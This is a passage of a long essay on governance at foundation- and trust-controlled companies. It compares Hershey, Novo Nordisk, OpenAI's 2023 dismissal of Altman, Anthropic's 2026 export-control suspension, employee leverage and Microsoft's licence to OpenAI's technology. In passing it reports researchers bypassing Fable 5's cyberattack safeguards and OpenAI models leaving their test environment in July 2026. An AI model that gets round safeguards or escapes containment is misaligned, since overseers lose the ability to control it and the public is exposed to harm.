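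This testimony is consistent with the finding that product safety was not the cause of the dismissal, but it conflicts with the suggestion that the two sides had simply fallen out. If Altman did resist oversight, the directors had lost trust in him for a reason central to their job, since a board without reliable information cannot supervise a company's safety work or anything else. Toner and Sutskever had taken part in the dismissal and had reasons to defend it. OpenAI, for its part, never published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with the testimony.

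The testimony also suggests the decision was less hasty than it seemed. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors had time to collect evidence, but they seem to have done much less to prepare for the days after the announcement. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed.

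### Kurie's reading of Hershey as a precedent

Kurie, an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey, sees the same pattern in both American cases. The Hershey trustees tried to give up control of a company and OpenAI's directors tried to assert it, but both groups said they were acting for the public good. In each case, other stakeholders challenged their authority, and the state eventually had to mediate. Kurie concludes that a charity that controls a large company needs the trust of several groups, including employees, neighbours and the people it was set up to help. If it loses that trust, disputes within the board become political.

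The Hershey case supports him. Fisher's office had favoured diversifying, and he went to court only after weeks of protest. Kurie expects organised groups to play a similar part at OpenAI. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian foundations, unions and nonprofits, already watches the company. The coalition cannot force OpenAI to do anything, but it can make it politically damaging for the attorney general to ignore a problem.

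The comparison works better for OpenAI's restructuring, where long negotiations gave outside groups time to organise, than for Altman's dismissal, which left them almost none. At Hershey, the judge issued an order 12 days after Fisher requested an injunction, which was fast for a court, but Altman was back at OpenAI within four days of his dismissal.

Two details in Kurie's account are also questionable. He writes that a sale to Wrigley would almost certainly have meant relocation or job cuts, but Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open. Wrigley might not have kept that promise, and Hershey announced layoffs in 2007 even without a sale. Kurie also links Altman's dismissal to a conflict between rapid commercialisation and product safety, but WilmerHale rejected that explanation in its review.

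### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation was in a much stronger position because it holds more than 70% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, enough to win any ordinary election of directors. In 2025 the foundation wanted to replace much of the board, but the board proposed adding a few people with new skills and otherwise maintaining continuity, and the two could not agree.

On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced a shareholders' meeting for 14 November. Helge Lund, the company's chair, said the board had taken the foundation's voting majority into account. He, the vice chair and five independent directors effectively conceded before the vote by choosing not to stand for election. The other five directors stayed, four of them elected by employees.

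The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) named its candidates the same day. Its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, would also chair the company's board, and Cees de Jong would be vice chair. The foundation said Sørensen would serve for two or three years, help the new management restore growth and find a long-term successor. It wanted the change immediately, rather than at the annual meeting in March 2026, because the company's market was moving quickly.

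Shareholders elected Sørensen and de Jong on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Some minority shareholders were unhappy but had no realistic way to change the result. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, an automated summary to be read with some caution, lists Norway's state investment manager as abstaining and CalSTRS, a Californian teachers' pension fund, as voting against the candidates.

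The foundation succeeded, but as a result Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company it is supposed to judge. That reduces the managerial distance that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, but his replacement, Lars Green, also sits on the foundation's board, according to Novo Holdings. Sørensen seems to have recognised the problem. BioSpace quotes him telling investors that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" in future.

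### Why only Novo's foundation succeeded

Four explanations are plausible: preparation, a ready successor, public reasons, and whether other people could leave or otherwise stop the decision.

| | Hershey Trust | OpenAI's board | Novo Nordisk Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Organised an auction, but underestimated local opposition | Collected complaints, but told almost nobody in advance | Placed its chair on the company's board as an observer |
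| Successor or buyer | Wrigley, with a $12.5 billion bid | Two interim chief executives within days | A chair and vice chair, named on the first day |
| Public reasons | The school needed safer investments | Altman had not been candid | The board needed new skills to restore growth |
| Who could stop it | The attorney general, through the courts | Employees and Microsoft | Nobody with enough votes |
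| Result | Abandoned after 54 days | Reversed after 4 days | Completed after 24 days |

Preparation helped Novo's foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that Sørensen became an observer on the company's board when Mike Doustdar replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive, and was due to become a full director in 2026. By October, Sørensen therefore knew the company's current problems as well as its history. OpenAI's directors had documents about Altman's conduct but had not prepared employees or investors for his departure.

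The lack of a settled successor made OpenAI's position worse. The board first appointed Murati as interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear. An automated summary of the trial evidence, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, says Murati privately supported the board's decision at first while also talking to Altman about his possible return. Employees had little reason to think the board could provide stability.

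OpenAI's directors also gave the public very little to judge them by. They accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving examples, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not check. Novo's foundation wasn't especially detailed either. It said the company needed new skills and perspectives, but it thanked the departing directors and did not list their mistakes.

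The Hershey case shows why none of these three advantages is enough. The trustees had a buyer, a large offer and a clear reason that the attorney general largely accepted. They still failed because Fisher could ask a court to stop them and voters wanted him to. At OpenAI, the opposition had no legal power over the board, but employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Novo's minority shareholders could sell their shares, but that would not have deprived the company of cash or changed the result.

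The power of opponents is therefore the best single explanation for who won. It also helps explain the timing, because an employee needs only an afternoon to threaten to resign, while even an urgent court case takes weeks. But three cases are too few to rule out the other explanations, and the explanations probably interact. If OpenAI's directors had published some of their evidence or had a respected successor ready, fewer employees might have threatened to leave.

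Novo's foundation also had an easier task than OpenAI's board. It was replacing directors, most of whom had little daily contact with the company's 78,400 employees, and it fully supported the chief executive. OpenAI's board was removing its chief executive, Altman, and many employees were loyal to him. The replacement of Novo's chief executive, Jørgensen, earlier in 2025 is a closer match, and it shows that a foundation-owned company can make such a change without losing control of events.

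Under OpenAI's present structure, the OpenAI Foundation could not easily do what Novo's foundation did. It has at least as much formal power, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be replacing themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) does not have this problem and could remove the four directors it elects, but it would need credible replacements willing to start at once.

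### Anthropic's few hours in June 2026

The US government gave Anthropic much less time than any of these boards had. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

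The next day officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. The department then imposed export controls, which barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without government approval.

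Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the order's arrival at 5:21 pm in Washington. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those Anthropic employed, and the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. It switched off both models for everyone by 10 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

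People disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it saw Fable as a security threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Both accounts can be true, because the earlier threat concerned a Mythos customer and the later order concerned a flaw in Fable. Still, the earlier threat gave Anthropic's leaders reason to plan for such an order.

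The two sides also disagree about who caused the deadline to pass without a deal. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to act and that the government issued the order reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that the process was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

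Neither Anthropic's statement nor Herrera and Nolan's account mentions a decision by the board or the LTBT. Herrera and Nolan report that Amodei called officials and that senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. Anthropic's October prospectus lists Amodei as a director, so at least one board member was closely involved. The other directors may have consulted with him privately, but the two accounts give no evidence either way.

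A full board meeting would probably have changed little once the order arrived, because refusing to comply could have brought criminal and civil penalties. The directors could have had more influence in the 90 minutes before the order, when Anthropic still had a choice, or before 9 June, when it decided that Fable's safeguards were good enough. It is unclear who makes the final decision on such a release. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board.

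The rest of the dispute moved more slowly. Talks in Washington ended on 16 June without an agreement. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous such weaknesses are. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (*Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, Xinhua, 2026).

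The controls lasted 18 days, not much less than the 24 days Novo's foundation needed. A board could have met several times in that time to discuss what Anthropic should offer the government. But it could not have used the courts, as the Hershey trustees did, in time to keep the models running. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic had to obey it that evening or risk the penalties.

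### Whether AI crises leave less time

The two AI crises were short for different reasons. In 2023, the pressure on OpenAI came from employees and a business partner who could act quickly. Similar pressure could arise at any company that depends on a few skilled people. Nothing about OpenAI's technology required a decision within four days, and WilmerHale found no safety emergency behind the dismissal. In June 2026, the technology was the reason for the urgency. Officials feared that people could use Fable 5 in cyberattacks, and they believed that each hour it stayed online extended the risk.

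A product recall at Novo Nordisk or Hershey could also be urgent, but Anthropic could withdraw its model from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. That speed makes it harder for a board to argue that a decision should wait for its next meeting.

OpenAI had a different kind of emergency in July 2026, when some of its models left their test environment. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But halting a release does not contain a model that has already left its test environment, so the employees running the test have to respond first.

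Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Directors who meet every few weeks can review those decisions, but in the first hours of an emergency they depend on rules they have already made, such as who may shut down a test and how soon the committee must hear about it.

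## What employees can do when they oppose a board

Employees who oppose a board can object formally through elected directors, works councils or unions, or they can threaten to leave together. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these options "voice" and "exit". He argued that people who can easily leave have less reason to stay and argue, but that managers listen more carefully to people who might go. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back by threatening to leave, without a seat on the board or a vote on its decisions. Bosch's workers fill half the seats on the company's supervisory board, yet they have not stopped the company from cutting thousands of jobs.

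### Formal voice at Bosch, Novo Nordisk and the Guardian

German law gives employees half the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 2,000 workers. At Bosch they have 10 of the 20. The owners can in practice choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie, so the employees cannot win a vote if the owners' side stays united. But board seats let employees learn about the company's plans early and help choose its top managers.

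Works councils, which staff elect separately, have more influence over job cuts. A German employer that plans large cuts must negotiate with the works council. The council can't veto the cuts, but it can insist on a "social plan" to compensate the people who lose their jobs. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, an arbitration panel can impose one.

In 2023 Bosch and its employee representatives agreed to rule out compulsory redundancies in the German car-parts business until the end of 2027. In September 2025 Bosch announced about 13,000 further job cuts, mostly in Germany, because the car-parts business's costs were too high for it to compete. The agreement still applied, so until 2028 Bosch had to rely on measures such as voluntary severance and early retirement. The agreement gave employees more time and better terms, but the owners' side still decided how many jobs to cut.

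Danish employees can elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, which gives them about a third of the board. At Novo Nordisk, employees elect four directors, as well as part of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board. The company still announced 9,000 job cuts in September 2025, more than a tenth of its workforce. The employees' directors could question the plan, but they were a minority and owed the same duty to the company as the other directors.

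The employees' seats were more useful two months later, when the foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board. The foundation has no vote in the employees' election, so it could not remove the four directors the staff had chosen. Employees kept representatives who knew what the old board had discussed, but they could not prevent the change.

Journalists at the Guardian relied on their union. In 2024 the Guardian's publisher negotiated the sale of the Observer, the Sunday newspaper it had owned since 1993, to Tortoise Media, a much smaller news company. Members of the National Union of Journalists voted overwhelmingly to strike, and stopped work for two days from 4 December and two more from 12 December. Many feared that Tortoise lacked the money to sustain the Observer and thought the Scott Trust was abandoning a newspaper it should protect.

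The trust approved the sale between the two strikes, and the sale went ahead in April 2025. The trust took a 9% stake in Tortoise, so it kept an interest in the Observer. Staff who did not want to move could take voluntary redundancy on improved terms. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the strikes, which failed in their main aim of stopping the sale.

The Guardian's journalists could interrupt work for a few days, but managers kept publishing without them. No rival had offered to hire the whole newsroom, and the journalists could not take the Observer's name or readers with them if they left. The dispute also shows that a company's staff can oppose the trust set up to protect its mission, while both sides claim to defend that mission.

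### The staff letter at OpenAI

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board on 20 November 2023. News organisations later counted more than 700 signatures from a workforce of about 770. On either count, more than nine in ten employees signed.

The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman and then resigned. They also wanted two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that its new AI subsidiary had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the new group would operate independently within the company.

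The employees won most of what they asked for. Altman and Brockman returned, and Taylor became chair. But Hurd did not join the new board, and Adam D'Angelo, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman, kept his seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at first. The departing directors therefore still had some bargaining power, even though almost all employees opposed them.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its valuation of roughly $29 billion in early 2023. If the company had failed, the sale would probably have been cancelled. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

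### Why the threat was credible

Leaving an employer alone is risky, but staying can be worse if everyone else goes. Suppose an employee values a place at an intact OpenAI at *S*, including pay, shares and interesting work, and values the job at Microsoft at *M*. If most colleagues leave, staying is worth nothing. If the employee thinks there is a probability *q* that most will leave, staying is worth (1 − *q*)*S* on average. Leaving is better when:

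*q* > 1 − *M* / *S*

If the Microsoft job is worth 60% as much as the old one, the employee should leave once the chance of a mass departure exceeds 40%. Without that offer, the next best job might be worth only 20% as much, and the chance would have to exceed 80%. Microsoft's offer lowered the threshold for everyone at once. Each new signature on the letter also made a mass departure look more likely, which could lead more employees to sign.

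The offer was credible because few people had experience building the most capable AI models, and Microsoft could afford to employ nearly all of them. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. Employees may not take code or confidential documents, but they keep their judgment about which methods work. Microsoft also had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the new group would not have had to start from scratch.

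By carrying out the threat, employees could still have destroyed the value of their own shares. Business Insider later quoted unnamed employees who said many colleagues had not wanted to work at Microsoft. Some signatories may have been bluffing, but the directors could not tell how many, and they would have risked the company by waiting to find out.

### What the signatures do not prove

In the letter, the signatories accused the directors of lacking competence and said they had "undermined our mission". Fan and Nguyen note that the signatories also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Most may have believed all of this. But an employee would also have signed if they only wanted to rescue the share sale, liked Altman, or did not want to be left behind if their colleagues quit.

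The formula above has the same limitation, because *S* can include money, friendships or belief in the mission, and a high value leads to the same choice whatever its source. Business Insider also mentioned pressure from colleagues, which would make a public list of names a poor measure of private opinion.

Mira Murati, who later criticised Altman in testimony, was the first to sign and left OpenAI less than a year afterwards. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Their signatures did not mean they had full confidence in the chief executive.

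Comparing employees who had many shares to sell with recent recruits who had none would help separate the motives. Even a large difference would need careful interpretation, because long-serving employees also knew Altman better.

### Pay and departures since 2023

Staff at AI developers have become much richer since Altman's return. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, nearly six times the valuation in the 2023 sale. Anthropic's listing also lets its staff sell shares without needing the company to organise a private sale. Fortune (2026) described easier sales for employees and early investors as one purpose of a listing.

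Rivals have also offered large sums to individual researchers. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect such sums. That month Meta hired three researchers together from OpenAI's Zurich office, and it recruited several of their colleagues soon afterwards.

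Small groups can matter even when nobody makes a public threat. In 2021, a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, a direct competitor. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Murati's AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz. A large developer would survive losing three people, but for a young company it can mean losing much of its leadership in a day.

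Employees with large unsold holdings lose wealth if the board delays a profitable model, so they have a reason to resist. But those who have already sold millions of dollars of shares can afford to resign on principle. These incentives probably differ between an early employee who has cashed out and a recruit who bought a house expecting to sell shares later.

### Anthropic's Class E stock

Anthropic's employees have their own vote through Class E stock. Any ordinary shares they hold give them little influence because the founders can outvote them.

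The prospectus limits Class E to certain matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), calls these "specified protections". They do not include ordinary elections of directors, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and the founders together can elect the whole board. But if the founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT, as Mowshowitz concludes, the protections seem to include at least some of the trust's powers, so removing those powers would require the employees' consent.

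Before Anthropic filed to go public, it was harder to tell who could override its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, examined the company's charter as of early October and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. The trust's special stock could become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes of stock. From this, loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

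*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since filed its trust and founder agreements with the prospectus. The filing makes the arrangement more open than it was when the company was private, and it lets employees work out in advance what their votes could do in a dispute.

On that reading, the employees would decide any open conflict between the founders and the trust. Suppose the LTBT's four directors want to delay a model:

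| Founders' position | Employees' position | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Against the delay | Against the delay | Founders and employees could overrule the trust |
| Against the delay | For the delay | The trust keeps its powers, and its four directors can outvote the other three |
| For the delay | Against the delay | Employees could not overrule the trust alone, but they could threaten to leave |

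The trustees would have to persuade either the founders or the staff. OpenAI's directors faced a similar task in 2023, although no rule required it. An employee vote would also take longer to organise than a letter, which could give the trustees time to publish their reasons.

The distribution of Class E votes could affect the result. If each employee had the same number, recent recruits would have much of the power in a company that hires quickly. If employees with long service or large shareholdings had more votes, the people with the most to lose from a delay would have more influence.

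Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. The rule is reasonable because it stops staff at OpenAI or Google from voting on Anthropic's affairs. But employees who leave for a rival in protest also lose the votes they could have used to protect the trust. If the people most worried about safety left first, the remaining voters would be more likely to side with management.

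The founders' share will eventually lapse, and the employees' position after that is less certain. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. If employees need the founders' votes to overrule the trust, they will no longer be able to do so. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its stock. The company's directors would still have to follow its public benefit purpose, even if the new stockholder had no commitment to that purpose.

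### Employees who defend the mission

Staff can hold managers to a mission as well as threaten boards. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. The company had no nonprofit board or benefit trust that could have made that decision.

OpenAI's staff had a smaller success in May 2024. Departing employees had risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign agreements never to criticise the company. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce them. Former employees can now speak with less financial risk, which makes it easier for outsiders to learn about safety problems.

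Employees who acted alone or in small groups achieved less. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved his team, and he went to Anthropic. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to hear their objections to OpenAI's planned restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had far more leverage over the result than the former employees.

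The Google employees' protest against Project Maven is the best evidence that employees can enforce a mission, but it was a fairly easy case. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so managers gave up little money, and few employees stood to lose much. Both groups would stand to lose far more if a company proposed holding back its most profitable model. The 2023 OpenAI staff letter doesn't show how employees would respond to such a proposal, because the signatories' financial interests aligned with their stated view of the mission.

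Staff are also an important source of information for boards. KSL names two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, the head of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official. They need employees to explain what a model can do and which tests it failed. The LTBT is further from the work because its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's report on the prospectus. An engineer who finds a problem may have to decide whether to bypass several layers of managers to reach anyone independent.

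Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Such a committee would be more useful to staff if they could contact it directly without fear of dismissal. Directors could also learn employees' views through the committee, rather than from a mass letter when there is little time left to respond.

### What happens as AI does more of the research

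Employees were powerful in 2023 because OpenAI could not continue without them. AI developers are now trying to hand much of their research to AI. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models would build better models. Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

If the plan succeeds, a mass resignation will be less of a threat to the company. With enough computing power and capable models, a company could keep developing new models with a small part of its present staff. Rivals would have less reason to hire everyone who left, which would reduce *M* in the formula above and make each employee more cautious about leaving. A board could then dismiss a chief executive with less fear of losing the workforce, but a chief executive could also ignore employees who objected to an unsafe release.

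The change may make most employees easier to replace, but people who control access to computing, supervise the AI researchers or understand the security systems could become harder to replace. Fifty such people could agree on a joint threat more quickly than 700 could. But they would probably be senior and well paid, so their interests might be closer to the founders' than to those of the staff as a whole.

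Employees' votes depend less on scarce skills. Bosch's workers keep their ten board seats even when the company wants fewer workers, and Anthropic's employees could keep their Class E votes after AI had taken over much of their work. But if Anthropic needed only a few hundred employees, they could decide whether the founders may overrule the trust, and Anthropic's managers would have hired most of them.

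## Investors that supply computing power and hold technology rights

AI developers need chips and data centres as much as they need staff, and much of that equipment belongs to companies that also own shares in the developers. Such an investor is a strategic partner, meaning that it also supplies the developer, finances it, distributes its products or holds rights to its technology. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI, rents computers to it, sells its models, has a licence to its technology until 2032 and builds competing models.

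Minority shareholders in Hershey and Novo Nordisk have much less to bargain with. They receive dividends, can sue directors who break the law, and can vote, but the controlling owner can outvote them. If they sell their shares, as unhappy investors in Novo Nordisk could have done in 2025, the company loses nothing it needs. Hershey does need traders to supply its cocoa, but it can buy from other traders, and none of them has a right to its recipes.

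### What a strategic partner can withhold

| Role | What the partner could do | How soon it would hurt | What a board could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Refuse new money | Months, or weeks if cash is low | Build reserves and sell shares to others |
| Cloud provider or owner of rented chips | Switch off servers, or deliver new ones late | Minutes for running servers, months for new ones | Go to court, or move work to another provider |
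| Lender | Refuse more credit, or demand overdue payments | At the next payment date | Keep enough cash to pay without new loans |
| Distributor | Stop selling the developer's models | Weeks | Sell directly and through other distributors |
| Licensee | Keep using a model that the board wants to withdraw | At once, if the model is dangerous | Put a right to suspend use in the licence |
| Competitor | Hire staff or win over customers | Days for staff, months for customers | Offer staff better terms, or release a better product |

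A cloud provider is unlikely to take the most drastic of these steps, switching off a paying customer, because it would probably be in breach of contract and its other customers would start looking for a replacement. More realistically, it could delay the developer by putting another customer first in the queue for new chips and blaming a shortage. The developer might win damages years later, but by then its rivals would have released their models.

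A partner's shareholding also gives it a reason not to harm the developer. Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, would profit from harming it only if Microsoft's own products gained more than its stake lost in value.

Partners can also learn things that other shareholders don't. In June 2026, Amazon reported a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 to the US government, which Amazon's own researchers had found. Amazon may have acted purely out of concern for security, but its influence in this case did not depend on votes.

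### Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. Fortune (2025) puts the total at more than $13 billion. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, cites Microsoft's latest annual accounts as showing that Microsoft had promised $13 billion and paid $11.9 billion of it.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their main agreement twice within six months. In October 2025, Microsoft announced both its support for OpenAI's restructuring and an extension of its rights to OpenAI's technology (Microsoft, 2025), which suggests that it gave its support in exchange for the extension. OpenAI also gained, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft announced the second set of changes on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

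| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Rights to research methods | Until an expert panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 at the latest | No change announced |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for other companies' software only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
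| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Azure purchases | OpenAI promises to buy a further $250 billion | No change announced |

The April 2026 terms are now in force. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, confirms that Microsoft and OpenAI extended their partnership in October 2025 and April 2026 and that Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's models and infrastructure.

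Microsoft has not explained what it means for OpenAI's products to ship "first" on Azure. According to Index.vn, it could mean a period of exclusivity or just that Microsoft will be among the earliest sellers. Index.vn also reports that the April deal removed the risk of Microsoft suing OpenAI over its agreement with Amazon. If so, exclusivity had given Microsoft a way to delay OpenAI's other partnerships in court.

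Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter was roughly the same, so it needed other money for nearly everything else it bought. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, according to CentrumXP.

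By then Microsoft had signed another $329 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres. It needs large customers to fill them, so a sudden break with OpenAI would hurt it badly. It would also lose money if OpenAI's directors held back a popular model. This dependence makes Microsoft less likely to cut OpenAI off but more likely to oppose a pause.

### How the licence weakens a decision to withhold a model

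Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. According to Fortune, OpenAI might have been able to use this power to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft worried that it would declare AGI prematurely. The nonprofit's board could therefore have penalized Microsoft severely, although this would have been hard to do while most experts disputed that AGI had arrived.

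The October agreement required an independent panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and it let Microsoft keep its model rights afterwards. In April the companies made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, so Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to know what the two companies owe each other (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's directors can no longer end Microsoft's licence to its models by declaring AGI.

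Suppose the directors fell out with Microsoft and somehow stopped giving it new models. Microsoft could still use the ones it had. If a model loses a fraction *d* of its commercial value each year and the licence has *T* years left, the total value of the old models, measured in years of an up-to-date model, is:

(1 − (1 − *d*)^*T*) / *d*

Microsoft's licence has about six years left.

| Value that a model loses each year | Value of the old models over six years | Compared with six years of up-to-date models |
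|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 years' worth | 61% |
| 50% | 2.0 years' worth | 33% |
| 75% | 1.3 years' worth | 22% |

AI models have become outdated quickly, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. OpenAI's directors would still have considerable bargaining power over money, because Microsoft's licence would lose most of its value without new models. Microsoft could recover some of that value by improving the old models itself.

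Commercial value is the wrong measure when the directors' concern is safety, because a model that can help someone attack a computer network can still do so after newer models overtake it. Microsoft's rights include model weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so OpenAI could withdraw a dangerous model from its own products while Microsoft continued to offer it.

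OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve important releases. In 2022, before GPT-4 was released, Microsoft used an early version of it in a small test of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. No serious harm followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used the model, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the test later.

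OpenAI may not be able to keep a model from Microsoft by using it only internally. The October agreement counts models intended only for internal use as part of OpenAI's research. Microsoft has rights to that research until 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that happens sooner. Microsoft also has rights to models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies have not publicly defined.

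It is unclear whether Microsoft could release a model that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had stopped. The committee's powers come from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which Microsoft did not sign. Microsoft would have its own good reasons not to release a model that OpenAI had publicly called dangerous, including possible lawsuits and its customers' reaction. But Microsoft's managers would make that decision. A clause allowing the committee to suspend Microsoft's use of a particular model would settle the question.

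Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. On an earnings call in 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was selling its own MAI models to customers such as Shutterstock and the advertising group WPP, and using OpenAI's intellectual property to cut its costs. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so, its models must stay below a limit on computing power, but that limit is far above what leading models used at the time.

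### Microsoft's part in Altman's return

Eldar and Ørberg blame Microsoft's influence for the nonprofit board's defeat in 2023. Critics of OpenAI often go further and describe Microsoft as having de facto control, meaning it could decide what OpenAI did without a majority of the votes.

There is good evidence that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI. It offered to hire Altman and his staff. According to Semafor, OpenAI had also received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised, much of it in the form of cloud computing, so Microsoft could have put heavy pressure on a board that resisted. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights it needed to continue without OpenAI, and added, "We are below them, above them, around them." After the crisis, Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it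 gave up in July 2024.

But Microsoft had no seat on the old board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. A company with real control could have prevented the decision. The employees' opposition and the board's poor preparation would have hurt the directors even if Microsoft had stayed neutral.

The employees' threat probably needed Microsoft's hiring offer to be fully convincing. Microsoft was the only prospective employer with rights to the technology the employees had been working on, though Marc Benioff of Salesforce also publicly offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who resigned. But if the staff had accepted the dismissal, Microsoft would have gained two executives and the board would have survived. The board gave way to employees and Microsoft together, so Eldar and Ørberg's explanation overstates Microsoft's role.

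In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control it. The regulator was deciding whether it could review the partnership as a merger, not whether the nonprofit could pursue its mission. Its finding is still more persuasive than most outside opinions because it had evidence from both companies.

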